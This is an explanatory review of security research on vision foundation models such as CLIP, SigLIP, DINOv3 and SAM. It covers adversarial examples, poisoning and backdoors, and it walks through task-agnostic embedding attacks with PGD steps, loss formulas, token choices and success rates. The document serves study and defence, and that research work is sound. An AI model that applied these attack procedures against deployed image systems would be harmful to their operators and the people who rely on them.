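# Safety research on vision foundation models: attacks, defences and open problems

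## What are vision foundation models, and how can they be attacked?

A vision foundation model is a large image model that a developer trains once on a broad collection of images and that many other people reuse for their own tasks. For each image, it produces an embedding, a list of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers that describes what the image contains. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a model a general-purpose feature extractor. Well-known examples include OpenAI's CLIP, Google's SigLIP, and Meta's DINO and Segment Anything series. A hospital or robotics company can download one of these models and train only a small extra part on top, which takes far less data and computing power than training a whole model.

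The encoder, or backbone, turns an image into numbers. The head is the small task-specific part on top of it. Most of the security questions arise from this split, because the encoder is usually public and the head usually is not.

### From pixels to tokens

Most current encoders are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted this architecture from language processing. A transformer takes a sequence of vectors called tokens, which in text stand for words or parts of words. For an image, the model has to make tokens out of pixels.

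A vision transformer cuts an image of H × W pixels into squares P pixels wide, which gives N = HW/P² patches. A 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches yields a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers (red, green and blue values), which the model multiplies by a learned matrix to get one token. It then adds a learned position vector to each token, since the token doesn't otherwise include the patch's location in the image. The model also puts a class token at the front of the sequence, which doesn't correspond to any patch and comes to summarise the whole image.

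Attention layers then relate the tokens to each other. A layer computes three vectors from each token, called the query, the key and the value. To update token i, the layer takes the dot product of token i's query with every token's key, scales the results, and turns them into weights that sum to one. Scaled results of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds the products to get the update. A small network then processes each token separately. The Base model, which has 86 million parameters, performs this whole procedure 12 times, and the Large model, which has 307 million, performs it 24 times.

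An ordinary convolutional layer mixes only neighbouring pixels, whereas attention connects all parts of the image from the first layer. A change in one corner can therefore alter every token.

### One encoder, many heads

An encoder with 16-pixel patches returns one class token and 196 patch tokens for that 224 × 224 image, and different tasks use different tokens. For classification, a single linear layer on the class token is often enough. Segmentation, which labels every region of an image, can use the same kind of layer on each patch token. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) tracked their model during training with one linear layer for ImageNet classes and another for segmentation. A depth head uses the patch tokens to predict distances. Image retrieval needs no trained head, because the system compares embeddings by the angle between them and returns the closest.

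Vision-language models answer questions about images in text. They add a component called a projector, which converts the encoder's tokens into vectors that a language model can process alongside words. For *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 such models from 70 vision encoders and three language models. They first trained only the projector, then the projector and the language model together. They never trained the encoder, so each finished model contains the encoder exactly as its developer released it.

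### What the main families learn to do

The families differ mostly in their training task.

**CLIP** learns to match images with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each training batch held N = 32,768 pairs. Write sᵢⱼ for the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, and τ for a learned scaling constant. Training then raises

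exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)

for every image i, which means the true caption has to outscore 32,767 wrong ones. A matching term does the same for each caption against all the images.

This gives a classifier that needs no labelled training images, an approach called zero-shot classification. A user writes a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each class, embeds the sentences and the image, and picks the class whose sentence embedding is closest to the image's. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 classes. This matched the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures. Using the "photo of a" template instead of bare class names added 1.3 percentage points, and averaging 80 templates added another 3.5. CLIP did badly on satellite images, tumour detection and counting objects.

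The text encoder generates the classifier, so an attacker who has both public encoders and can guess the class names and templates can rebuild it themselves.

**SigLIP** keeps the matching task but changes the loss so that each image-text pair becomes a separate yes-or-no question, independent of the other pairs in the batch. Its successor, introduced in *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), beats the original at every model size on zero-shot classification, on retrieval and as the encoder of a vision-language model. It seems to have kept its lead since, as Georgia Tech course slides still treated it as the frontier model of this type in September 2026 (Xia and Liu, 2026, *CLIP → SigLIP 2*).

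**DINO** models use no text. Training runs two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, on different crops of the same image, and adjusts the student until its output matches the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, which is why the method is called self-distillation. DINOv2 had up to 1.1 billion parameters and trained on 142 million images. Siméoni and colleagues scaled DINOv3 to 6.7 billion parameters, and the core of its training set was 1.689 billion images selected from about 17 billion public Instagram images.

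Scaling up caused segmentation to get worse after roughly 200,000 training steps because the patch tokens were losing their local detail, although classification kept improving. Gram anchoring fixes this by pulling the similarities between all patches in an image back towards those produced by an earlier version of the model. Meta then distilled the big model into smaller ones, which are often the ones people run. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images, used four of them, with 86 to 307 million parameters.

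**MAE** (masked autoencoder) is trained by hiding most of an image's patches. The encoder processes the remaining patches, and a decoder reconstructs the missing pixels.

**Segment Anything** (SAM) outlines objects in response to prompts, and these outlines are called masks. Meta released the first version in April 2023 after training it on 11 million images, according to The Decoder's report on SAM 2. The original took points and boxes as prompts, and SAM 2 added video. *SAM 3* (2025) accepts a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns a mask for every instance. Meta announced the current release, *SAM 3.1*, on 27 March 2026. It tracks up to 16 objects in one pass.

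As of late 2026, the versions to look for in a security study are SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and SAM 3 or 3.1. In January, *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026) named SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and SAM 3 as the leading models of their kinds. Many attack papers test older models.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model errs. Let x be the original image, y the correct answer, f the encoder and g the head. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that solves

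maximise L(g(f(x′)), y) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The constraint keeps the alteration small, within the perturbation budget ε. To get a chosen wrong answer t, the attacker instead minimises L(g(f(x′)), t) under the same constraint.

The norm ‖·‖ determines which changes count as small. The usual choice is L∞, which measures the largest change to any single value, so every pixel may change, but none by more than ε. L2 measures the overall length of the change, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest barely change. L0 counts how many values change, regardless of the size of each change.

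Digital images normally store each colour channel as a whole number from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness). Papers rescale this to the range 0 to 1, which is why budgets appear as fractions of 255. A budget of 4/255 lets each channel of each pixel change by at most four levels, or 1.6% of the full range, so a value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. With a budget of 8/255, the range is 112 to 128. People have trouble seeing either change in most photographs.

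The standard way to find x′ is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs the gradient of the loss, which gives for each pixel the direction that makes the model's answer worse, and how steeply. One step of the common L∞ version is

x′ ← Π[x′ + α · sign(∇L)],

where α is the step size and Π pulls any pixel that has left the permitted range back to its edge. (With a plus sign this is really ascent. The name comes from optimisation, where people usually minimise.)

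For example, an image might have three grey pixels with values 100, 150 and 200, and the attacker may change each by at most 4 levels, with a step size of 2. After a few steps, the values are 103, 149 and 200, and the gradient is +0.8, −0.1 and +0.3. The attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so the pixels move by +2, −2 and +2, to 105, 147 and 202. The first pixel is now 5 levels from its original value, so projection moves it back to 104, giving 104, 147 and 202. The attacker then recomputes the gradient and repeats the process, typically for tens of steps.

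Published attacks differ in their details. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) took 50 steps at a budget of 8/255 and used the gradient itself instead of its sign. They then rounded the result to whole grey levels, saved it as an ordinary PNG file and reloaded it before testing. This matters because an attack that works only on unrounded values would fail once the image was saved.

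A change of only four grey levels can have a large effect because the attacker moves all 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image in a harmful direction at once. To a first approximation, the loss can rise by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If every value had a gradient of size 0.001 and ε were 4/255, the loss would rise by about 2.4, enough to cut the probability of the correct class from 90% to under 9%. The effects of random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the loss by about 0.006. Real models are not this linear, which is why PGD takes many small steps, but aimed changes still raise the loss more than random ones.

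Pulfer and colleagues therefore separate robustness, which they define as stability under ordinary degradation such as blur or compression, from security, which is stability under attack. Their classifier and segmenter, built on a frozen DINOv2 encoder, handled ordinary edits well but failed under attack. Liu and colleagues tested six CLIP and DINOv2 models on nine kinds of ordinary edit and found that the embeddings often drifted apart. Blurring that imitates frosted glass lowered zero-shot ImageNet accuracy by 9.4%. The two findings are compatible because Liu and colleagues mainly measured how far embeddings spread over the full range of each edit, while Pulfer and colleagues checked whether the final answer held up. In later work on attacks, "robust accuracy" usually means accuracy under attack, which falls under what Pulfer and colleagues call security.

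### What an attacker can choose

Altering the input is only one way in. The options below combine fairly freely.

| Choice | Option | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any error (untargeted) | Pushes the output away from the correct answer, wherever it lands |
| Goal | A chosen error (targeted) | Pushes the output to one particular wrong answer |
| Knowledge | White-box | Holds the model's weights and computes exact gradients |
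| Knowledge | Black-box | Lacks the weights; works from the model's outputs, or prepares the attack on a surrogate, a different model to which the attacker has full access |
| Point of entry | Input image | Alters an image that a finished system will process |
| Point of entry | Training data | Plants harmful examples where a developer will collect them (poisoning) |
| Point of entry | Released weights | Tampers with a model and republishes it, for instance with a backdoor |
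| Point of entry | Query interface | Sends chosen images to a running service and uses the answers to steer an attack or copy the model |

Researchers use "black-box" differently. In *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2025) use it only for attackers who work from a model's answers to their queries, and call the surrogate method "grey-box". But Pulfer and colleagues, like many others, call the target of a surrogate attack black-box.

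The training data of foundation models is unusually open to outsiders. CLIP's image-text pairs came from public web sources and DINOv3's main pool came from public Instagram posts, so a stranger could at least get an image into the pool. The image might not survive selection, since the main DINOv3 curation step kept only about one image in ten.

### Why a shared public encoder changes the stakes

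When every company trained its own network, white-box attacks were mostly confined to research, because outsiders seldom had the weights they needed. Outsiders can now download the weights of models such as CLIP and SAM 3. OpenAI published CLIP's weights in 2021. Meta's *facebook/sam3* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, shows how to load SAM 3 in a few lines of code, though visitors must first agree to share their contact details.

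Very different systems use the same encoders. LLaVA, a widely copied vision-language model, uses CLIP's encoder. DeepSeek-VL2 combines encoders from SigLIP and SAM, according to *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026). The robot-control model OpenVLA relies on DINOv2 or SigLIP, according to *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025). Some systems use the encoders for security checks. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) puts linear heads on frozen encoders, including DINOv3 and SigLIP, to detect people who hold a photograph or mask up to a face scanner. Even SAM 3 takes its image and text encoders from Meta's Perception Encoder, which was already public.

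This gives the attacker something between white-box and black-box access. They may not know the head g, or even what the system is for. But the encoder f does most of the computation, and the attacker can run it, compute its gradients and test attacks on it offline for as long as they like, without querying the target. If x′ moves the embedding far enough, any head that uses the embedding receives the wrong input.

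Better encoders may make this worse. Siméoni and colleagues promote DINOv3 as a single frozen backbone that can serve many tasks from one forward pass, without fine-tuning. This saves a great deal of computing, but it also means that the deployed encoder matches the public file, and that one altered image could cause errors in the classifier, the segmenter and the depth estimator together.

The attacker still has to work out which encoder a system contains, and there are many candidates (the study by Yang and colleagues includes 70). Some developers also train the encoder further. *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough* describes a training stage that updates CLIP's encoder along with the projector and the language model, which leaves the public copy similar but not identical to the deployed one. The attack then has to transfer from one to the other, and experiments are needed to show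 how often it does. Sharing encoders could also help defenders, since developers could download a hardened encoder in the same way, although they would generally have to retrain any head they had fitted to the old embeddings.

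## What has the research covered, and what has it neglected?

The evidence on vision foundation models is spread over many papers, most of which test one method on a few models. Several groups have surveyed this work. The broadest survey is *Safety at Scale* (2025), in which Ma, Gao and colleagues cover six classes of large model: vision foundation models, language models, image-text models such as CLIP, vision-language models, image generators, and agents. They searched by keyword for particular model types and threats, manually removed papers that were not technical or not about safety, and sorted the rest by the attack or defence each proposes. An earlier version covered 390 papers, about 60% on attacks and 40% on defences.

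### The tally for vision models

The chapter on vision foundation models accounts for 57 of those 390 papers and deals with pre-trained vision transformers and SAM. It covers adversarial examples, poisoning and backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and later activates with a particular input pattern, called the trigger.

| Model | Threat | Attack papers, earlier version | Attack papers, enlarged version | Defence papers, earlier version | Defence papers, enlarged version |
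|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | Adversarial examples | 19 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Vision transformers | Backdoors | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| SAM | Adversarial examples | 8 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| SAM | Backdoors and poisoning | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 34 | 35 | 23 | 25 |

These counts include papers that the chapter describes in its text but leaves out of its summary table. The table has 17 rows for adversarial attacks on vision transformers and 13 for defences. One SAM paper takes up two rows because it presents two attacks.

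The enlarged version of the survey covers 574 papers, up from 390, but its chapter on vision foundation models gained only three, so the chapter's share fell from about 15% to 10%. Papers on language models, image generators and agents now make up about 71% of the total. The journal version, dated 15 September 2025, has the same title and also gives vision foundation models their own chapter.

Part of the drop probably comes from incomplete updating, though researchers may also have moved on from vision models. The enlarged chapter omits the task-agnostic attacks that Pulfer and colleagues ran on DINOv2, which date from March 2025 and fit its subject exactly. It also still describes ASAM as the only defence for SAM, a few paragraphs after introducing a second one, *Robust SAM* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

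### What the counts can bear

The defences for vision transformers equal the attacks in number, at 19 each, but only ten of the defences change how a vision transformer is trained or built, or use its internal workings to detect an attack. The other nine are purification methods, which process an image before it reaches the model to destroy any adversarial perturbation. These can run in front of almost any classifier, and Ma and colleagues describe several as general methods for vision models.

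The SAM rows need a similar correction, because only one of the two papers listed as attacks under backdoors and poisoning is about planting a backdoor in SAM. The other, UnSeg, is meant to protect people. It adds faint noise to pictures so that nobody can usefully train a segmentation model on them without permission.

A bigger problem is that many of the papers tested DeiT, which appears in 11 of the 17 rows for adversarial attacks on vision transformers. DeiT is a vision transformer, but its developers trained it as a classifier on ImageNet, a far smaller dataset than those used to train CLIP and DINOv3. Some rows also include older convolutional networks. The original DINO appears in one of the 17 rows, and CLIP and DINOv2 appear nowhere in the chapter's summary table. The survey puts CLIP in a separate class of vision-language pre-training models, and its vision chapter has no heading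 for DINOv2.

The mismatch may matter little for some findings. An attack that manipulates attention exploits a mechanism that DeiT and DINOv2 share, so it's reasonable to expect some version of it to work on both. But success rates and robust accuracies from DeiT can't replace measurements on CLIP or DINOv2. An attacker on DeiT usually knows the classes and the head, which an attacker on a shared encoder may not. A defence that relies on ImageNet labels during training also has no obvious equivalent for a model that learned without labels.

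Most attacks in SAM research target the model that Meta released. However, six of the eight attack papers tested only on images from SA-1B, the dataset Meta used to train SAM. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how the attacks would perform on medical scans or other images unlike the training data.

Ma and colleagues also draw a conclusion about test data that their own table doesn't support. They write that attacks are "more versatile, while defenses struggle to generalize across different datasets". Most of the adversarial defences for vision transformers list only ImageNet and CIFAR, a collection of tiny pictures in 10 or 100 classes, but five of the 13 also list other data, such as street scenes, traffic signs and faces. Only one of the 17 attacks does. The claim holds up better for backdoors, where two of the five attacks use other datasets and neither of the two defences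 in the table does. But a lack of tests on other data, such as medical images, doesn't show that a defence fails on them.

The survey deliberately omits technical details and experimental analyses, so it can't be used to determine which attacks are strongest. Its tables list each method's name, year, category, target models and datasets, but not its success rate or perturbation budget. An attack that works on 95% of images and one that works on 20% would each count as one paper.

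*Trustworthy Large Models in Vision* (Guo, Xu and Liu, 2023), an older and smaller review, includes a table of the settings and results of nine attacks. In one, altering 0.0001% of CLIP's training samples produced the attacker's chosen error 40% of the time. In another, a backdoor in 0.01% of the samples worked 50% of the time. The experiments differ too much for the attacks to be ranked, but readers can see how little access the attacker needed.

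### What a stricter review would add

A systematic review in the strict sense describes its search in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. *Safety at Scale* describes its keyword search only in general terms. Two reviews from neighbouring fields describe their searches more precisely.

*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) follows PRISMA 2020, a standard set of reporting rules for systematic reviews. It lists its three databases (Google Scholar, Scopus and Web of Science), its search string and its period (October 2017 to February 2026). The review assessed 48 studies for quality and kept 32. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) also reports that its reviewers, who screened studies independently, settled 109 disagreements by consensus. They read 606 studies in full and applied six quality criteria to the 88 that were eligible.

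If reviews of safety research on vision foundation models stated their search dates, readers could tell whether a missing paper was published too late or the search missed it. With inclusion criteria, reviewers would have to decide whether an ImageNet classifier counts as a foundation model. Reviews currently count defences that survived an attack designed with full knowledge of them together with defences tested only against a standard attack. Quality appraisal would probably help most, because it could separate the two.

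A strict search procedure wouldn't guarantee good coverage, though. The one-pixel review could search for its field's settled name, "one-pixel attack", but research on shared image encoders has no such name. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) cites attacks on "pre-trained encoders" by Ban and Dong (2022) and Zhou and colleagues (2023). These attacks don't depend on the downstream task, which makes them central to the security of foundation models, but the vision chapter of *Safety at Scale* lists neither. A search built around "ViT" and "SAM" could easily have missed them.

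Ma and colleagues had good reason to make their survey broad. Of the 12 earlier surveys they compared it with, only one covered vision foundation models, and none covered every class of model in the comparison. They chose to explain the main approaches across many models and threats. Fully appraising the quality of 574 papers would have taken so long that much of the material would have been out of date before publication.

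The survey distinguishes ten types of attack, but its vision chapter has headings only for adversarial, backdoor and poisoning attacks. It has none for copying a model or extracting private information. Researchers have studied both, however, and the reference list of *BESA* (2025), a paper on copying encoders, includes several earlier papers on each.

### What the other reviews cover

The other reviews of 2025 and 2026 fill some of these spaces, but each has a different boundary.

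Gupta and Passerone review robustness to changed conditions, noisy or distorted images, and adversarial attacks. They compare the main kinds of defence and discuss how to measure robustness. Their overview of foundation models includes CLIP, DINOv2 and SAM, but their own demonstrations use ConvNeXt, ViT, ResNet and Inception-V3 models trained on ImageNet, the same mismatch as in *Safety at Scale*.

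In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) classify backdoor attacks by when the attacker plants the backdoor, what the trigger looks like, whether the poisoned examples carry false labels, how the model stores the backdoor, and which task it affects. They cover tampered encoders that pass a backdoor on to the systems built from them, which the vision chapter of *Safety at Scale* does not. They find that many established defences work against a fixed, reusable patch but struggle when the trigger varies from image to image or arrives through a compromised encoder. They call for defences with provable guarantees, benchmarks that span several tasks, and tests against attackers who adapt to the defence.

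*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) concentrates on CLIP. It sorts 16 defences into ten that change training, two that adjust the model for each test image, and four that need no training. Unlike *Safety at Scale*, it also compares six of the defences under identical conditions on nine datasets. On a dataset of pet photographs, for instance, undefended CLIP falls from 87.4% accuracy to 1.0% under attack, while the best defence, a training-free method called COLA, keeps 77.2%. The training-free methods generally perform best, but the comparison uses only one attack, a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255, and does not show whether they would still perform best against an attack designed to defeat them.

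*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) barely covers vision encoders. The survey reviews literature up to May 2025 on nine issues, including bias and privacy. It groups models into four classes: language models, multimodal language models, image generators and video generators. DINOv2, which turns an image into an embedding, fits none of them. The survey mentions CLIP alongside multimodal language models, although it defines that class by text output and CLIP doesn't generate text.

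*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies threats by whether the attacker uses data or a model, and whether the target is data or a model. Poisoning uses data to damage a model. Membership inference uses a model to find out whether an item was in its training data, and model extraction uses a model to build a copy of it. The scheme covers much of what the vision chapter of *Safety at Scale* lacks, but the examples given for its four classes don't include adversarial images, the most heavily studied threat in that chapter.

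None of the six reviews covers every point at which a reusable image encoder can be attacked, from its training data and released weights to the images and queries it later receives. Someone choosing between CLIP, DINOv2 and SAM would have to combine several reviews and would still have no common measurement of the three models. Only Fu and Zhang compare rival defences for a widely used encoder on the same test, and they used a mild one.

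Researchers have also only recently studied some basic questions about encoders. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (May 2026) presented what its authors believed to be the first targeted attack on pre-trained encoders. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as such an attack, because Gupta and Passerone describe earlier work in which Zhao and colleagues used CLIP as a surrogate to make targeted adversarial images, then fooled other vision-language models with them. Even if that work is excluded, 2026 is late for a first targeted attack, since OpenAI published CLIP's weights five years earlier.

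## Can an encoder be attacked without knowing what it is used for?

An encoder can be attacked without knowing what it is used for if the attacker knows which public encoder the system contains and the developer hasn't changed it much. A task-agnostic attack alters an image to make its embedding as different as possible from the original's, without using the head or the correct answer.

Pulfer and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests of this idea, on 18 self-supervised encoders and, in smaller experiments, on CLIP and SigLIP.

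### How the attack works

Let f be the encoder, x the original image, x′ the altered image, and μ the average embedding of a set of ordinary images. The attacker minimises

cos(f(x′) − μ, f(x) − μ)

while keeping the alteration within the budget. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Subtracting μ helps because some encoders produce embeddings that share a large component across all images. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the average was (10, 0). The embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) would look almost identical, with a similarity of 0.98. After subtraction they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a similarity of −1. In practice, subtracting μ strengthened the attack only modestly, lowering accuracy from 9.2% to 6.2% for an MAE encoder and from 0.4% to 0.2% for DINOv2.

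The procedure is PGD with a different loss:

1. Run a set of ordinary images through the encoder and average their embeddings to get μ. These images don't have to come from the target system.
2. Compute f(x) − μ for the original image and keep it fixed.
3. Compute f(x′) − μ for the current version of the image, and its cosine similarity to the fixed embedding.
4. Take a PGD step that lowers this similarity and stays within the budget of 8/255.
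5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been 50 PGD steps.

This attack needs a little random noise added to the image first. The similarity is at its maximum when x′ equals x, so the gradient there is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The pseudocode from Pulfer and colleagues, however, starts from the unaltered image. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) had already attacked DINO and DINOv2 in much the same way in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, and they began with random noise.

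### Which tokens to attack

The attacker can disturb the class token, the patch tokens or both. Pulfer and colleagues compared these options on a frozen DINOv2 ViT-S, a small model with 21 million parameters. They trained one head for classification and another for segmentation, and also built a separate attack for each head.

They held the attacks to the same image quality, a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 40 decibels. PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared change in grey levels. At 40 dB, MSE = 65,025/10,000 ≈ 6.5, which gives a root-mean-square change of about 2.5 grey levels, with some values changing by more and others by less. This average falls to about 1.4 grey levels at 45 dB and rises to about 4.5 at 35 dB.

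| What the attack disturbs | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean images) | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Class and patch tokens | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| Output of the classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Output of the segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 |

The segmentation score is mean intersection over union. For each class, it divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area they cover together, then averages over the classes.

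The patch-token attack did almost as much damage to each task as the attack designed for that task. Pulfer and colleagues express this as relative efficiency:

η = 100 × (score under task-agnostic attack − clean score) / (score under task-specific attack − clean score)

For segmentation, this is 100 × (11.6 − 81.4)/(9.2 − 81.4) = 100 × 69.8/72.2, or about 97%. For classification, it is 100 × 96.2/96.3, which rounds to 100%. The attack built for segmentation reaches only 58% on classification because it leaves 40.6% of the answers correct.

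On the larger ViT-B, the patch-token attack reached 102% on segmentation, slightly outperforming the attack built for the task. The percentage is relative to the result of that one attack, so a better attack on the segmentation head would lower it.

The table gives less support to the idea that task-specific attacks harm only the task they target. The attack on the classification head cut the segmentation score to 19.8%, about as low as the class-token attack did. In the published examples, the outlines of the objects hardly changed, but the segmenter gave them the wrong class.

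An attacker who knows nothing about the head should probably target the patch tokens, even if the head is a classifier. This is a little surprising, because the patch-token attack moved the class token less than an attack on the class token itself did (the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked class tokens was −0.3, compared with −0.8). How far an embedding moves is evidently a poor guide to how much damage the attack does.

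An attack's success also depends on which layer it targets. Attacks on the last layer worked best. An attack on the class token in the sixth of the 12 layers left classification accuracy at 91.1%, but attacking the third layer left it at 27.1%, so the effect doesn't simply grow with depth. Pulfer and colleagues have no explanation for why attacks on the middle layers are weaker.

### From retrieval to captions

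The same attack worked on quite different applications. Pulfer and colleagues tested image retrieval on photographs of Oxford buildings and measured mean average precision, which is highest when all the matching pictures come first. On the easy version of the task, the attack reduced the score of DINOv2 ViT-S from 82.1 to 0.6 and that of the largest DINOv2 model from 85.2 to 7.4, so size helped slightly.

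One attack reduced CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes, from 55.95% to 0.03% without using CLIP's text encoder or the class names.

PaliGemma is a Google vision-language model that combines a SigLIP encoder with the Gemma language model. Pulfer and colleagues attacked only SigLIP, so they did not need to run the much larger language model to create the attack. The attack lowered PaliGemma's score on CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match ones written by people, from 131.4 to 16.4. PaliGemma had captioned one picture as three dogs sniffing near a fire hydrant, but after the attack it described a cat eating a dead mouse. When the change to the images was smaller (45 dB), the score was still only 33.0.

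Question answering degraded less. Accuracy fell from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions and from 76.9% to 41.6% on open questions. A model can get many yes-or-no questions right by guessing, so 76% doesn't mean it still recognised three-quarters of the images.

Depth estimation seems harder to disrupt this way. When Kowalczuk and colleagues attacked the embeddings of DINOv2 ViT-B, the depth error rose from 0.46 to 1.29, while an attack on the depth head raised it to 2.74. By the formula above, the relative efficiency is 36%. The task-agnostic attack is also not a sufficient test of a defence. An encoder that Kowalczuk and colleagues hardened with adversarial fine-tuning kept 73% accuracy on CIFAR10 when they attacked its embeddings, but only 2% when they attacked the classifier's output.

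Researchers have since extended the method to other kinds of encoder. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) attacks encoders for microscope images of tissue, also by minimising the cosine similarity between clean and attacked embeddings. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) attacks models built on public video encoders, again without knowledge of the task or its data.

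### What happens when the developer adapts the encoder

All these results rest on the assumption that the deployed encoder matches the public one. Pulfer and colleagues also adapted three encoders to ImageNet classification and attacked the adapted versions with images made using the original public weights. They measured accuracy on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easy classes.

| Encoder | Accuracy under attack, encoder unchanged (%) | After LoRA fine-tuning (%) | After full fine-tuning (%) |
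|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN (another self-supervised encoder) | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

Fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training small additions to some of them, gave almost no protection against the attack. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, nearly neutralised it. For comparison, the unchanged DINOv2 scored 90.5% on clean images.

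The likely reason is that LoRA changes much less of the encoder than full fine-tuning does. A square weight matrix for embeddings of length 768 contains 589,824 numbers. At the setting used here, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, 768 × 8 and 8 × 768, which together have 12,288 trainable numbers, about 2% as many as the original. Pulfer and colleagues added them only to the query and value matrices in the attention layers, so most of the computation stayed the same as in the public model. A pixel change that was harmful before will usually still be harmful. Full fine-tuning can shift every layer, so the effects of the thousands of tiny pixel changes no longer add up in the same way.

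Other experiments suggest that full fine-tuning doesn't always stop these attacks. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, published in 2023, reports that its attack still worked well after full fine-tuning. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* tested six fine-tuned encoders, and its attack still produced the attacker's chosen answer at average rates of 84% to 100%, depending on the encoder. The paper attributes this to the encoder's weights, which changed little during fine-tuning because they had already nearly converged.

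The amount of fine-tuning may explain why these findings differ. Pulfer and colleagues trained on ImageNet, which has over a million images, while the targeted attack was tested on encoders fine-tuned on STL10, a much smaller dataset. The attacks and architectures also differed, so this is a guess. A direct test would fine-tune one encoder by increasing amounts and repeat the same attack each time. Until someone does that, developers shouldn't treat a short fine-tuning run as a defence. The threat model in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* assumes that attacks survive fine-tuning, but the 92.4% figure contradicts this for at least one important encoder.

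Attackers could try to imitate the developer's fine-tuning, but they usually lack the data. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested how much knowing about the fine-tuning helps an attacker. They built 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones, using four tuning methods and four datasets, then made attacks on one classifier and tried them on others from the same backbone, in about 20,000 pairings. They also attacked the backbone alone, using cosine distance. The backbone attack beat a strong black-box method that relied on queries to the target, and often came close to white-box results. It also generally beat attacks on a surrogate built with only partial knowledge of the target, so a bad guess about the head can be worse than ignoring it. However, the backbones were older models such as ResNet-50 and a small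 DINO, and did not include CLIP or DINOv2.

Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that resizing or flipping an image also weakens their attack, and they expect this to limit its real-world impact. The limitation is serious because many services automatically resize uploaded pictures. But an attacker who knows the resizing step could include it when computing the gradient, so resizing alone would be a fragile defence.

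Choosing the wrong encoder is an even bigger problem for the attacker. At 40 dB, attacks rarely transferred from one encoder to another, and they transferred inconsistently even between sizes of the same model. Larger changes to the image and better optimisation helped. Pulfer and colleagues made attacks on iBOT, a relative of DINO, at 32 dB (about 6.4 grey levels) and tested them on DINOv2. Ordinary PGD left accuracy at 85.5%, while a method designed for transfer lowered it to 39.2%.

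### From any wrong answer to a chosen one

Task-agnostic attacks are older than the current encoders. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvEncoder, which makes a single perturbation for use on many images. A small generator network turns fixed random noise into the perturbation. The generator is trained to push the embeddings of altered images away from those of clean images. It is also trained to change the images' high-frequency content (fine texture and edges), because image models depend heavily on texture.

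With a budget of 10/255, AdvEncoder's average success rates ranged from 67% to 83% across 14 encoders pre-trained on ImageNet. The attacker needed neither the pre-training data nor the downstream data. All the encoders were ResNet-18 models, which are small convolutional networks, so these results are weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a large vision transformer.

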